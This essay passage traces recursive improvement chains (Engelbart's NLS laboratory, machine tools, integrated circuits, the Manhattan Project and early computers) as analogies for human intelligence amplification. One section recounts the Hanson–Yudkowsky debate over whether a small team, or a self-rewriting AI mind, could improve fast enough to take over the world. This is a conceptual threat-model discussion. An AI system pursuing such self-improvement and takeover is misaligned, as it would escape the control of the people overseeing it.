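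ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, according to Bardini and Friedewald. Engelbart remembers ARPA and Air Force money lasting until 1977, but says that from 1974 it went increasingly to applications specified by others, and that his own line of work "virtually stopped". The accounts agree that support for the recursive part of the plan failed in 1974. Engelbart also gives different staff numbers, about 18 people in 1969 and 45 by 1976. If he is right, the laboratory was still growing after it had almost stopped doing next-stage work.

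SRI sold the system in 1977 to Tymshare, a computer-services company that marketed it for office use under the name Augment. Engelbart's daughter and business partner, Christina Engelbart, writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit* that Tymshare cut both the bootstrapping work and the group of outside users he had built up to test new ways of working, despite his efforts to keep them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the missing explosion

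In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the example of Engelbart's laboratory to question whether a small team could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. He imagined a firm called UberTool, whose tools would keep improving one another until the firm could more or less take over the world. Engelbart had no such ambition, but his laboratory was the closest real example Hanson knew. It had a skilled team, a long head start and a good understanding of what computers would become.

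In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson observes that Engelbart's group came nowhere near displacing anyone. Its tools did not seem to make the group radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He doubts that showing Engelbart a modern computer would have helped much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates. He then asks why we should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would not.

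Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, replied that the laboratory's loop was "insufficiently recursive". He thought Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking happens in hidden brain processes that software cannot reach. A word processor makes cutting and pasting easier, but it doesn't produce good sentences or arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. Engelbart had also imagined people using computers as intelligently as he would, but no software then available could give an average user his ability.

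Yudkowsky compares the tools to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. An optimising compiler applied to its own code might make itself 50% faster, but running it again would gain nothing, because the faster version uses the same methods to improve code. He also supposes a team whose tools make it 50% more productive, which leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%. Its output would rise by about two-thirds in total, so thirty people could do the work of fifty. That would be a good result for a laboratory, but it would hardly matter against an outside world with a thousand times as many people.

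Dependence on others would weaken the loop further. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the total by 0.5%. This resembles Hanson's argument about the wider community. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly over what it implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks a mind able to rewrite itself could take over more and more of the work that Engelbart had to leave to outsiders.

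The figures are hypothetical, and Yudkowsky admits that he is inferring a lot from a single paper. His argument from the unchanged brain would also apply to the Scientific Revolution, which didn't alter anyone's brain. Yet in his next essay he remarks that the Scientific Revolution had improved our thinking more than computers had so far. The Scientific Revolution gave people better methods and institutions, which were part of what Engelbart hoped to develop. A better explanation is that the laboratory didn't find equally powerful methods in the time it had.

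Hanson's evidence also has a weakness. Engelbart's group had lost its leading engineers by 1971 and most of its research money by 1974, so it was a poor test of how much a team can gain from better tools. But the behaviour of the network's users supports him, since they had simple programs that many people were improving and saw little reason to adopt Engelbart's more powerful system.

### The violin and the market

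Alan Kay, a leading researcher at PARC, had a different explanation. The blog post *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* quotes him as saying Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that "most people don't want to learn the violin". NLS took practice to use well because users had to learn its codes, conventions and extra keypad, while most computer buyers wanted something they could use immediately.

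The keypad took five hours of practice, much less than a violin, but it was only one part of a complicated system. Kay's remark explains well why casual users were indifferent, but not why the laboratory itself faltered, since English and Rulifson had learned the system long before they left.

*Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* argues that professionals also had little use for tools that, like the violin, take long practice to master. Employers care about how well worker and machine perform together, and can often improve this more cheaply by making the machine smarter and letting the operator know less. Less skilled employees are also easier to replace. The writer had worked in derivatives trading and watched banks build more and more of the traders' knowledge into software. But operators who rarely practise cannot take over when the automation fails.

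One reader, Gene Golovchinsky, objected in the comments that a difficult task does not need a difficult interface. A pilot needs great skill, but the controls should not make flying harder. By the same reasoning, Engelbart could have served experts without making them learn so much about the system.

The economic argument also leaves out the people who do the automating. A bank needs able programmers to build a trader's knowledge into software, and it has a strong reason to make them more productive. Programmers were also the people Engelbart wanted to augment first. Employers could well pay for better programming tools while wanting less-skilled workers elsewhere, so the argument explains why NLS sold poorly to ordinary offices better than it explains why the loop ended among its builders.

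Engelbart came to think that the market hadn't been ready for what he offered, and that he couldn't blame it for that.

### Gain, will and money

Lack of will is the least convincing of the three possible reasons the chain stopped. Engelbart was still promoting his plan in his eighties. Despite the complaints in her memo, Feinler ended it by endorsing his dream of a shared workshop for thinking. The engineers who went to PARC continued to develop interactive computing, so they didn't leave for lack of interest in it, though they may have preferred to do that work without Engelbart.

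Loss of funding was the immediate reason the recursive work nearly ceased. The work depended on a few government agencies, and they came to want something else. But those agencies had supported it for about eleven years without seeing a gain large enough to make other research centres demand the system. The gain seems to have been real but modest, and it took training to obtain. That would explain why the laboratory's progress never accelerated, and it probably made the funding easier to lose. With more money, the laboratory might have built several more versions of NLS, each somewhat better than the last, without building them any faster.

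This judgement is tentative because nobody measured much. A better-managed laboratory might have kept its veterans and found out whether whole groups working in the system could make larger gains.

The chain did continue elsewhere in a different form. PARC redesigned the system to be easy to use, keeping the mouse but pairing it with an ordinary keyboard. Bardini and Friedewald credit Xerox, Apple, Microsoft, Netscape and the physics laboratory CERN with bringing such ideas into general use. Engineers then used computers to write better programming languages and design better chips, and Yudkowsky accepts that some of this came close to a repeatable cycle. He calls the result a "broad slow cascade", spread over the whole economy. Most of these companies wanted sales, so the later stages were largely by-products of commercial work.

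In *Working Together*, Engelbart and Lehtman (1988) acknowledge that personal computers greatly increased individual productivity, but argue that they set back the tools for organisations that people had developed on older, shared machines. Engelbart had counted on those group tools to produce the next stage of improvement by helping people improve their methods together.

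## Machine tools and computer chips

Engelbart tried to build a recursive chain but lost his funding. Machinists and chip makers took similar chains much further, although most of the people who paid them wanted guns, engines, missiles or games. Machine tools are only a parallel to intelligence amplification, because a better lathe does not make anyone better at thinking. Chips come closer, because computers take over part of the thinking.

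### From cannon to steam engines

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a way of boring cannon by rotating the casting instead of the boring bar, which made the bore much more accurate. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, credits Johan Maritz with a similar method in 1715. Armies and navies paid for this work because they wanted better guns.

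The piston of James Watt's improved steam engine had to slide freely without letting steam escape, but his cylinders of hammered iron were out of round and leaked. Wilkinson's gun-boring method did not fully solve this because a cannon is closed at one end, so the bar that carries the cutter is supported only at the other end and can bend. A steam cylinder is open at both ends, and around 1775 Wilkinson built a machine whose bar ran through the cylinder with a support on each side, as the website History of Information explains. Watt wrote to the engineer John Smeaton that a cylinder 72 inches across would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point.

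In its catalogue entry for the surviving boring bar, the Science Museum Group judges that the success of Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton depended entirely on that tight fit. The two men gave Wilkinson an exclusive contract to supply cylinders. Their customers were mostly mine owners who wanted to use less coal to pump out water and had no interest in machine tools.

In 1776 Wilkinson installed one of the first Boulton and Watt engines at an ironworks of his own, to blow air into a blast furnace. His boring machine had made the engine possible, and the engine now helped him make iron for more engines. The loop was incomplete because the engine only supplied power, and somebody still had to work out how to bore more accurately.

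A workshop can make a tool more accurate than any it already has. Joseph Whitworth, another engineer, described one way in 1840, using three rough iron plates. A worker compares them in pairs and scrapes away the high spots until every plate fits both of the others. Two plates can fit each other perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are all flat. The finished plates are flatter than anything else in the shop, and the worker can use one to check the bed of the next lathe. Ashby's claim that a designer can make something more capable than the designer is literally true here.

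### Muskets, sewing machines and bicycles

The US Army wanted muskets with interchangeable parts, so that soldiers could mend a broken gun with a piece from another one. Until then, armourers had filed each part to fit a particular gun. David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) describes how the Army's Ordnance Department supported decades of work on gauges and special machines at its armouries and among its contractors. John Hall made a rifle with interchangeable parts at Harpers Ferry in the 1820s, and the armouries did the same with their standard muskets in the 1840s. Interchangeable guns cost more to make at first, which would have put off most private gunmakers, but the Army cared more about repairs than about the price.

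Mechanics then took these methods to other industries. The sewing-machine firm Wheeler & Wilson hired men with armoury experience in the 1850s. Its rival Singer kept filing parts to fit by hand for many years and still became the largest maker, which Hounshell attributes largely to its marketing. In 1878 Albert Pope had his first American bicycles made in a Hartford sewing-machine factory that already had much of the necessary equipment.

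The standard explanation for this spread is what the economist Nathan Rosenberg called technological convergence in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Muskets, sewing machines and bicycles look nothing alike, but their makers all have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal, so a toolmaker who solves a problem for one of them can sell the solution to the others.

The universal milling machine is a good example. During the American Civil War, a musket maker in Providence, Rhode Island, wanted cheaper twist drills, whose spiral grooves workers were filing by hand. The local firm Brown & Sharpe, which made sewing machines and measuring tools, designed a milling machine that could cut the grooves. It could also cut gears and many other shapes, so the firm sold it widely, including to machine builders. Brown & Sharpe also trained workers who left to found inventive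 firms of their own.

In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's account of machine tools to computing. He emphasises that competing suppliers build up a common pool of knowledge by serving many kinds of customer, and adds that in some parts of computing the main customer is a technologist. Such a customer may use the product to make the next one.

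### Missiles and the first chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors, other components and their connections in a single piece of material. The US armed forces wanted something like it because their electronics kept failing. *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper (Slomovic, 1988), cites a 1952 study which found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of its vacuum tubes. The Air Force's B-58 bomber had about twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17, and each one could fail. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official Air Force Systems Command account from the mid-1960s, treats reliability as the main problem and making equipment small as the lesser one.

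That account also gives the Defense Department and the Air Force much of the credit for the "birth and explosive growth" of chips, but the case for crediting them with the birth is weak. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though he knew of the government's interest. A year later, Robert Noyce at Fairchild saw how to manufacture chips in quantity. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding a different approach to miniaturisation, and Slomovic points out that the integrated circuit fitted none of them.

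Military buyers have a much better claim to credit for the chip industry's growth. IBM, then the industry's largest private component customer, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 computers. Leslie Berlin, a Stanford historian quoted by FedTech (2018), says the Defense Department would pay almost anything for a light, reliable circuit because its missiles depended on one. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a paper on the military's role, also describes the military as a buyer that cared little about price. The table shows chip shipments to federal and other buyers in millions of dollars, based on Slomovic's figures; the split up to 1964 is an estimate.

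| Year | Federal share | Federal buyers | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Two programmes moved chips into large-scale production. NASA announced in 1962 that the guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum, Apollo needed 200,000 Fairchild chips, and Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips by 1965.

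FedTech (2019) repeats a newspaper's claim that Apollo bought about 60% of all American chips made between 1962 and 1967. This can't be right by value, because the table implies that all federal buyers together bought about 56% over those years, and Minuteman accounted for a good part of that. Apollo's share might have been larger by number of chips than by value, but 60% still looks much too high.

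Chip prices fell quickly. A November 1965 article in *Electronics World*, reproduced by RF Cafe, put the average price at about $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. Many early chips had cost more than $100, but by November 1965 Fairchild was selling a simple logic chip for 99 cents. Manufacturers process many chips together on a thin slice of silicon, and a large share of the early ones did not work. Big orders gave manufacturers practice, so more chips on each slice worked and each working chip cost less. The government also made payments while work was in progress, told manufacturers in detail what went wrong, and had rival firms produce the same design, which spread know-how.

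Lower prices brought in other buyers. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969. Purchases outside the government rose from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. In 1971, Intel introduced the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, in response to demand from makers of electronic calculators.

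Slomovic thinks the industry would probably have developed anyway, and that the government may have brought it forward by a few years at most. Large computers would eventually have needed chips for much the same reasons as bombers did. But according to one estimate reported by the National Academies, the government directly or indirectly funded 40 to 45% of the industry's research from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Without that money, the industry might have developed considerably later. In either case, weapons and the space race mainly affected when chips became cheap, and later customers decided what most of them were used for.

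### Chips that help to design chips

Early chip designers drew each layer by hand and cut the pattern into plastic film. A camera then reduced the pattern to make a mask for printing it on silicon. Computers gradually took over this work. SPICE, a program written at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s, predicted how a circuit would behave before anyone made it. An engineer could find a mistake in an afternoon instead of waiting weeks for a faulty chip to come back from the factory. In 1988 Slomovic called design software "absolutely essential" for laying out transistors and their connections. The largest chips now have tens of billions of transistors, far more than any team could place by hand.

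This is a strictly recursive chain, the kind Engelbart hoped for when he chose programmers as the first people to augment. Here, though, specialist firms such as Synopsys and Cadence can sell the software. Their programmers do next-stage work full time, and chip companies pay for it and recover the money from people who buy phones and cars.

More of the work of designing chips may become automatic. In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning program had arranged the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that usually takes engineers months. Google used the method on its own AI chips. Specialists who tried to reproduce the result found that older software often did as well or better, but Google disputes their tests. Even a large gain in design speed would shorten only one part of chipmaking, because a finished design still needs a factory and machines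 that can print it.

### Games and machine learning

Graphics processors are chips that draw images on a screen. Each image in a video game has millions of pixels, and each pixel can be calculated mostly independently of the others, so a chip with many simple processors can work on many pixels at once. Players wanted more realistic games and bought new graphics cards every few years, which paid for a series of faster chips from companies such as Nvidia.

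Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, also involves many simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. At first, researchers who wanted to use graphics chips for other work had to rewrite their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for general calculation. Nvidia wanted to open up scientific computing as a market, and it could afford to wait for customers because sales for gaming already covered the cost of the hardware.

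In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two gaming graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, their entry missed 15.3% of the pictures and the runner-up missed 26.2%. Machine learning later became a large market of its own, and chip companies began to design processors specifically for it.

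The gamers supplied money but no labour. If a company spends 15% of its revenue on research and receives $400 from the sale of a card, the buyer has contributed $60 to the next generation of chips. A buyer who uses the card only to play a game still has a reinvestment share of zero when it is measured by time. Boyden's worry that people will use better technology to amuse themselves looks less serious in this case, because the money they spent on amusement helped pay for the next stage, although somebody else had to do the research.

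### Eighteen times as many researchers

For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how many researchers the industry's research money could hire by adding up spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing by the income of college graduates. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at roughly 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to that growth therefore fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

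The factor depends on which research is included. Counting only the research that seems directly relevant to chips, judging by each firm's patents, lowers it to 8, and a broader count raises it to 26. For Intel alone it is 347, but that mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Missing data on firms that have since disappeared could exaggerate the trend, though Bloom and colleagues tried to include those firms. Nintil, a blog that examines the paper critically, mentions a later study that applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline. That study covered companies in general, so it is weaker evidence about chips.

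The paper measures progress by the percentage increase in chip density, which is the right measure for the question of how long the next doubling takes. A reasonable objection is that each researcher has become vastly more productive when progress is measured by density added. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips some 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling will add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. It seems odd to call that a failure of research. But a customer who already has a fast computer notices a doubling, and would hardly notice an improvement that was large by the standards of 1971.

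If progress is proportional to research effort, as the paper assumes, and the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, a doubling that took two years in 1971 would have taken about 36 years by 2014. In the formula for the time to the next stage, the work required rose at least 18-fold, and the effort rose to match. The difficulty probably increased even more than that, because the researchers of 2014 had far better computers and design software than those of 1971, and the measured decline in research productivity already includes the benefit of those tools. The loop between chips and design software existed, but it was much too weak to sustain Moore's law without a growing number of people.

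Bloom and colleagues suggest that the enormous effort may itself help explain the sharp decline. Chips have so many uses that companies had good reason to assign many researchers to improving them, and those researchers used up the easier improvements sooner.

### Money from people with other aims

A by-product chain can get money from buyers who already need its products, an advantage that a laboratory like Engelbart's lacks. Engelbart had to persuade a few agencies that better tools for building tools would be worthwhile one day. Texas Instruments could offer the Air Force a part for a missile that was already planned. Governments similarly had a reason to pay for the first electronic computers because they needed weapons calculations. Buyers with an urgent need will pay for early versions that are expensive and unreliable by later standards, and using them exposes faults that the developers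 might never find by themselves.

Paying for research out of sales can still work as progress gets harder, provided sales keep growing. If the effort needed for steady progress doubles every ten years, research budgets have to double as well. A company can manage this by selling more or by putting a larger share of its revenue into research, but it cannot raise that share forever. Chip makers kept finding new markets, first in weapons, then in computers, calculators, games and phones. A method of amplification that appealed only to people who wanted to invent its successor would have a much smaller market and might stall after one or two stages.

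When a technology's development depends on buyers, they decide its direction. The US military ran into this problem when other customers began buying more chips than it did. By 1977 federal agencies bought only 12% of American semiconductor devices, and commercial makers had little interest in chips that had to withstand radiation or stay in production for the whole life of a weapon. In 1979 the Pentagon started its own programme for very fast military chips, which was expected to cost about $200 million. By 1988 the cost was approaching $1 billion. Someone who wanted a particular next stage of human amplification could be in the same position if most customers wanted something else.

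The analogy also has a basic limit, which is that augmented people, unlike lathes, have aims and cannot be sold. A lathe's owner can use it to make another lathe or sell it to someone who will. A company that pays for an engineer's implant can offer her a job designing the next one, but she may refuse it or leave. A company that edits an embryo has even less of a claim on the child, whose later discoveries would belong to the child or to a future employer.

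This matters less when the method is separate from the person. Makers of software and implants can sell them to thousands of people who have no intention of working on the next version, much as a graphics-card company does. But chip makers also learned by producing large numbers of faulty chips and throwing them away, which nobody could do with people. A maker of implants would have to learn from far fewer failures, and a clinic that edited embryos would have to wait years to discover some of its mistakes.

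## Physicists, computers and nuclear weapons

Gamers and missile programmes paid for better chips but mostly left the research to others. In the atomic bomb project, some of the most capable scientists of the century did the weapons work themselves. Their ability did not come from amplification, but they are a reasonable stand-in for a first generation of augmented people because they were exceptionally capable and had just acquired a powerful piece of knowledge.

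### From fission to Los Alamos

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, physicists who had fled Nazi rule, worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he wrote the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the American government to act. The government's first grant was $6,000.

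Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The figure was much too low, but it implied that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. The British research that followed helped persuade the Americans to pursue one seriously. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, opened in spring 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its staff tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

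This effort, the Manhattan Project, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Los Alamos, where many of the famous physicists worked, accounted for only about 4% of the money. More than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced the uranium and plutonium. The physicists could not have built those plants without a government, however clever they were.

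### Why people joined and why they stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. In a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he says he convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never intended anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against the Germans.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, also call German work on the weapon the "main motivation" for American scientists. These seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory were arguing against a surprise attack on Japan, so they had a reason to stress a motive that had ended with Germany's defeat. But the letter that Einstein signed in 1939, long before anyone had a reason to misrepresent the motive, had already hinted at German interest in uranium.

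Some people had little choice. The Army drafted young men with technical training and assigned them to the project's laboratories through its Special Engineer Detachment, so their presence is poor evidence of what they would have done if free to choose. Many other workers did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The technical problem itself also attracted people. At a 1954 government hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with the result only after they have succeeded. He was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once a better design appeared, but he said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

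Rotblat heard much the same from his colleagues. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he recalls that they most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these people, who at least worried about the question, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This was his impression, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving while he was still there. But it fits what the physicist Richard Feynman later said about himself. Feynman had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he did not think to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

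Rotblat did reconsider. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own project, and Rotblat asked to go home. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily disprove the accusation from the dates, but he still had to tell colleagues he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Meitner had refused to join the project, but Rotblat was, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*, the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds.

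Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, and the cover story kept it from influencing anyone else. But it did change his own work. He spent the rest of his academic career on medical uses of nuclear physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

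### Three attempts to change course

The scientists who objected in 1945 mostly accepted that the bomb would exist and argued about its use. The Franck Report, dated 11 June, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Even without an agreement, it argued, the United States should delay revealing that the bomb worked, because other countries would then start later and with less confidence. Franck and his colleagues expected a rival to overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with some help from spies.

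Four other scientists advising the government on the bomb's use, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the idea of a demonstration. They could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago next asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Their petition, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated the day after the first test. Most signers were junior or middle-ranking staff, and at least a dozen worked in biology or health. Szilard also sent versions to other sites. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counts himself and about 150 others among the signers. Officers stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded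 him that scientists should not apply political pressure.

Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels, then held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor President Truman saw it, even though Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others did not want the work.

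In 1949 the objectors had much better access. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, and all eight members present advised against the effort, although they put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon, because it could kill vast numbers of civilians and the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

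The same report, by the General Advisory Committee (1949), recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and stepping up work on battlefield versions. The committee's members were willing to work on other weapons but objected to the hydrogen bomb. The commission referred the decision to the president. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Fermi had called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but he helped with calculations for it at Los Alamos that summer.

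The protests are relevant to augmented people because they show that able people's reluctance to build a weapon may not prevent it from being built. Several very able physicists did not want the next weapon, but the government needed only enough willing people to build it, and it controlled who could hear the objections.

### A computer for artillery and its first problem

Gunners need tables showing how to aim shells in different conditions. According to the American Physical Society's article *December 1945*, one trajectory took 40 hours to calculate by hand. In 1943 the Army agreed to pay for ENIAC, an electronic computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes, to calculate trajectories faster. The war ended before ENIAC's six programmers, all women, had the artillery calculations running.

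The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked at Los Alamos, arranged for the laboratory to use ENIAC first. In the Manhattan Project Voices interview *Nicholas Metropolis*, the physicist recalls von Neumann's argument that the Los Alamos problem would test about 95% of the machine's control units, compared with about 25% for the artillery work. ENIAC first ran the Los Alamos problem on 10 December 1945. APS says only that the program "likely" concerned the hydrogen bomb, because it is still classified. But the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, who had access to secret records, writes in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that it was the "Super problem", the first attempt to calculate whether Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb could work.

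The design used an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists at Los Alamos wanted to know whether the fuel would ignite, and whether the reaction would then spread through a cylinder of it. ENIAC's memory held only 1,000 bits, so they ran just the ignition problem, reduced it to one dimension and left out several effects. They learned very little about the weapon. Von Neumann estimated that doing the whole problem by hand would take 100 people four years.

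In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design that was also easier to calculate, and Los Alamos tested a bomb based on it in November 1952. Nobody completed a full calculation of the original design until the late 1960s. Fitzpatrick argues that a lack of computing power was one of the main reasons the hydrogen bomb took so long.

ENIAC's users soon took it well beyond its original purpose of calculating artillery trajectories. The historian Thomas Haigh, in a message quoted by Lewis (2015), estimates that it spent about 20% of its time on trajectories between 1949 and 1955. He also says that its designers developed the conditional branch while planning the trajectory calculations. A conditional branch lets a program choose its next step according to an earlier result, and almost every later program depends on it. In Haigh's account, the first program in the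 modern style to run on any computer was a 1948 simulation of atomic bombs for Los Alamos.

### Von Neumann's machine and its copies

In 1946 von Neumann began building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with help from people who had worked on ENIAC. It would hold its instructions and data in the same memory, so users could change the program without rewiring the machine.

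Weapons work helped to secure the money for von Neumann's computer, but he also wanted the machine for other sciences and had started a weather-forecasting project by 1946. George Dyson, who grew up at the institute and wrote a history of the computer project, oversimplified when he told The Technium that it "was funded to do H-bomb calculations" and was "a deal with the devil". Physics World's *Von Neumann's computer* (2012), a review, calls his book "fascinating but flawed". Von Neumann probably did not see the bomb as a painful concession, since the New York Review of Books describes him as an advocate of a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union.

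In summer 1951, a team from Los Alamos ran a hydrogen-bomb calculation on the Institute for Advanced Study's new computer day and night for about 60 days and found only about half a dozen errors, according to the institute's *Electronic Computer Project*. Los Alamos also built its own version, MANIAC, and used it for calculations for the 1952 test.

The institute made the design freely available, according to the Computer History Museum's *Invention and Influence*. Governments and laboratories around the world built seventeen similar machines, which the museum's *Establishing a Pattern* credits with making the shared memory standard. IBM drew on the design for the 701, its first large commercial computer for scientists, which it developed during the Korean War largely for defence customers. Meteorologists used the Princeton machine to model the atmosphere. The weapons laboratories also went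 on to apply computers to what *From Mars to Minerva* calls "a wide variety of physical problems".

The development of computers is a better example of a recursive chain than the bomb. People who had used or built one computer helped design the next, and each machine made its users better at problems limited by calculation. Von Neumann wanted both better computers and better weapons, but for the governments that paid, the computers were largely a by-product of seeking better weapons, much as cheap chips were a by-product of missile makers' purchases.

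Weapons work probably brought general-purpose computers forward by a few years at most. The EDSAC computer at the University of Cambridge, built mainly to serve the university's scientists, was running in 1949, two years before the Princeton machine. But its designers had learned from the American military projects, so we cannot infer from EDSAC how quickly computers would have developed in a peaceful world.

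### Would augmented people do the same?

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that very clever people will build weapons if they can, because it is famous for producing the bomb. Anyone who judges what brilliant people do by the most famous example will overestimate how often they make weapons. A fair test would choose a group of able people before knowing what they went on to do.

Rivalry between states also explains the physicists' careers much better than their ability does. Before 1939 most of them studied atoms and nuclei with no weapon in mind. They turned to the bomb during a war against a government that many had fled. When the war ended, Los Alamos lost much of its scientific staff, even though the work was as interesting as before and the hydrogen bomb was still unsolved. The Soviet test and the Korean War brought some of them back. Their ability changed little over those years,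 so it cannot explain why they moved in and out of weapons work.

Research funding followed a similar pattern. In 1960, near the peak of the Cold War, defence accounted for about half of all American spending on research and development, public and private. By 2022 its share was roughly a tenth. The share fell because companies' spending grew much faster than that of the armed forces, who still spent more on research in 2022 than in 1960, even after inflation. Defence takes close to half of the federal government's own research budget, down from about four-fifths in 1960. These figures exaggerate how much scientific thinking goes into weapons, because a large part of the defence total pays for testing and engineering. They still suggest that the share of talent going into weapons depends heavily on who is hiring.

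The same physics had peaceful uses, some of which Franck and colleagues had hoped for in 1945. In August 1946 a reactor at Oak Ridge sent its first radioactive carbon for civilian use to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Biologists used radioactive carbon to trace how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and the chemist Willard Libby, who had worked on uranium for the bomb, developed a way to date ancient objects with it. Doctors now use radioactive materials in tens of millions of scans a year, and nuclear power stations produce about 9% of the world's electricity. Peaceful uses were never fully separate from military ones, since most of these power stations use a type of reactor that the US Navy first developed for submarines.

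An augmented physicist in a peaceful country might therefore choose to work on medicine, as Rotblat did, or on generating electricity. If a war began, her government could offer her a laboratory and a frightening reason to work on weapons, and if she refused, it could ask someone else.

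## What the most able people do with their careers

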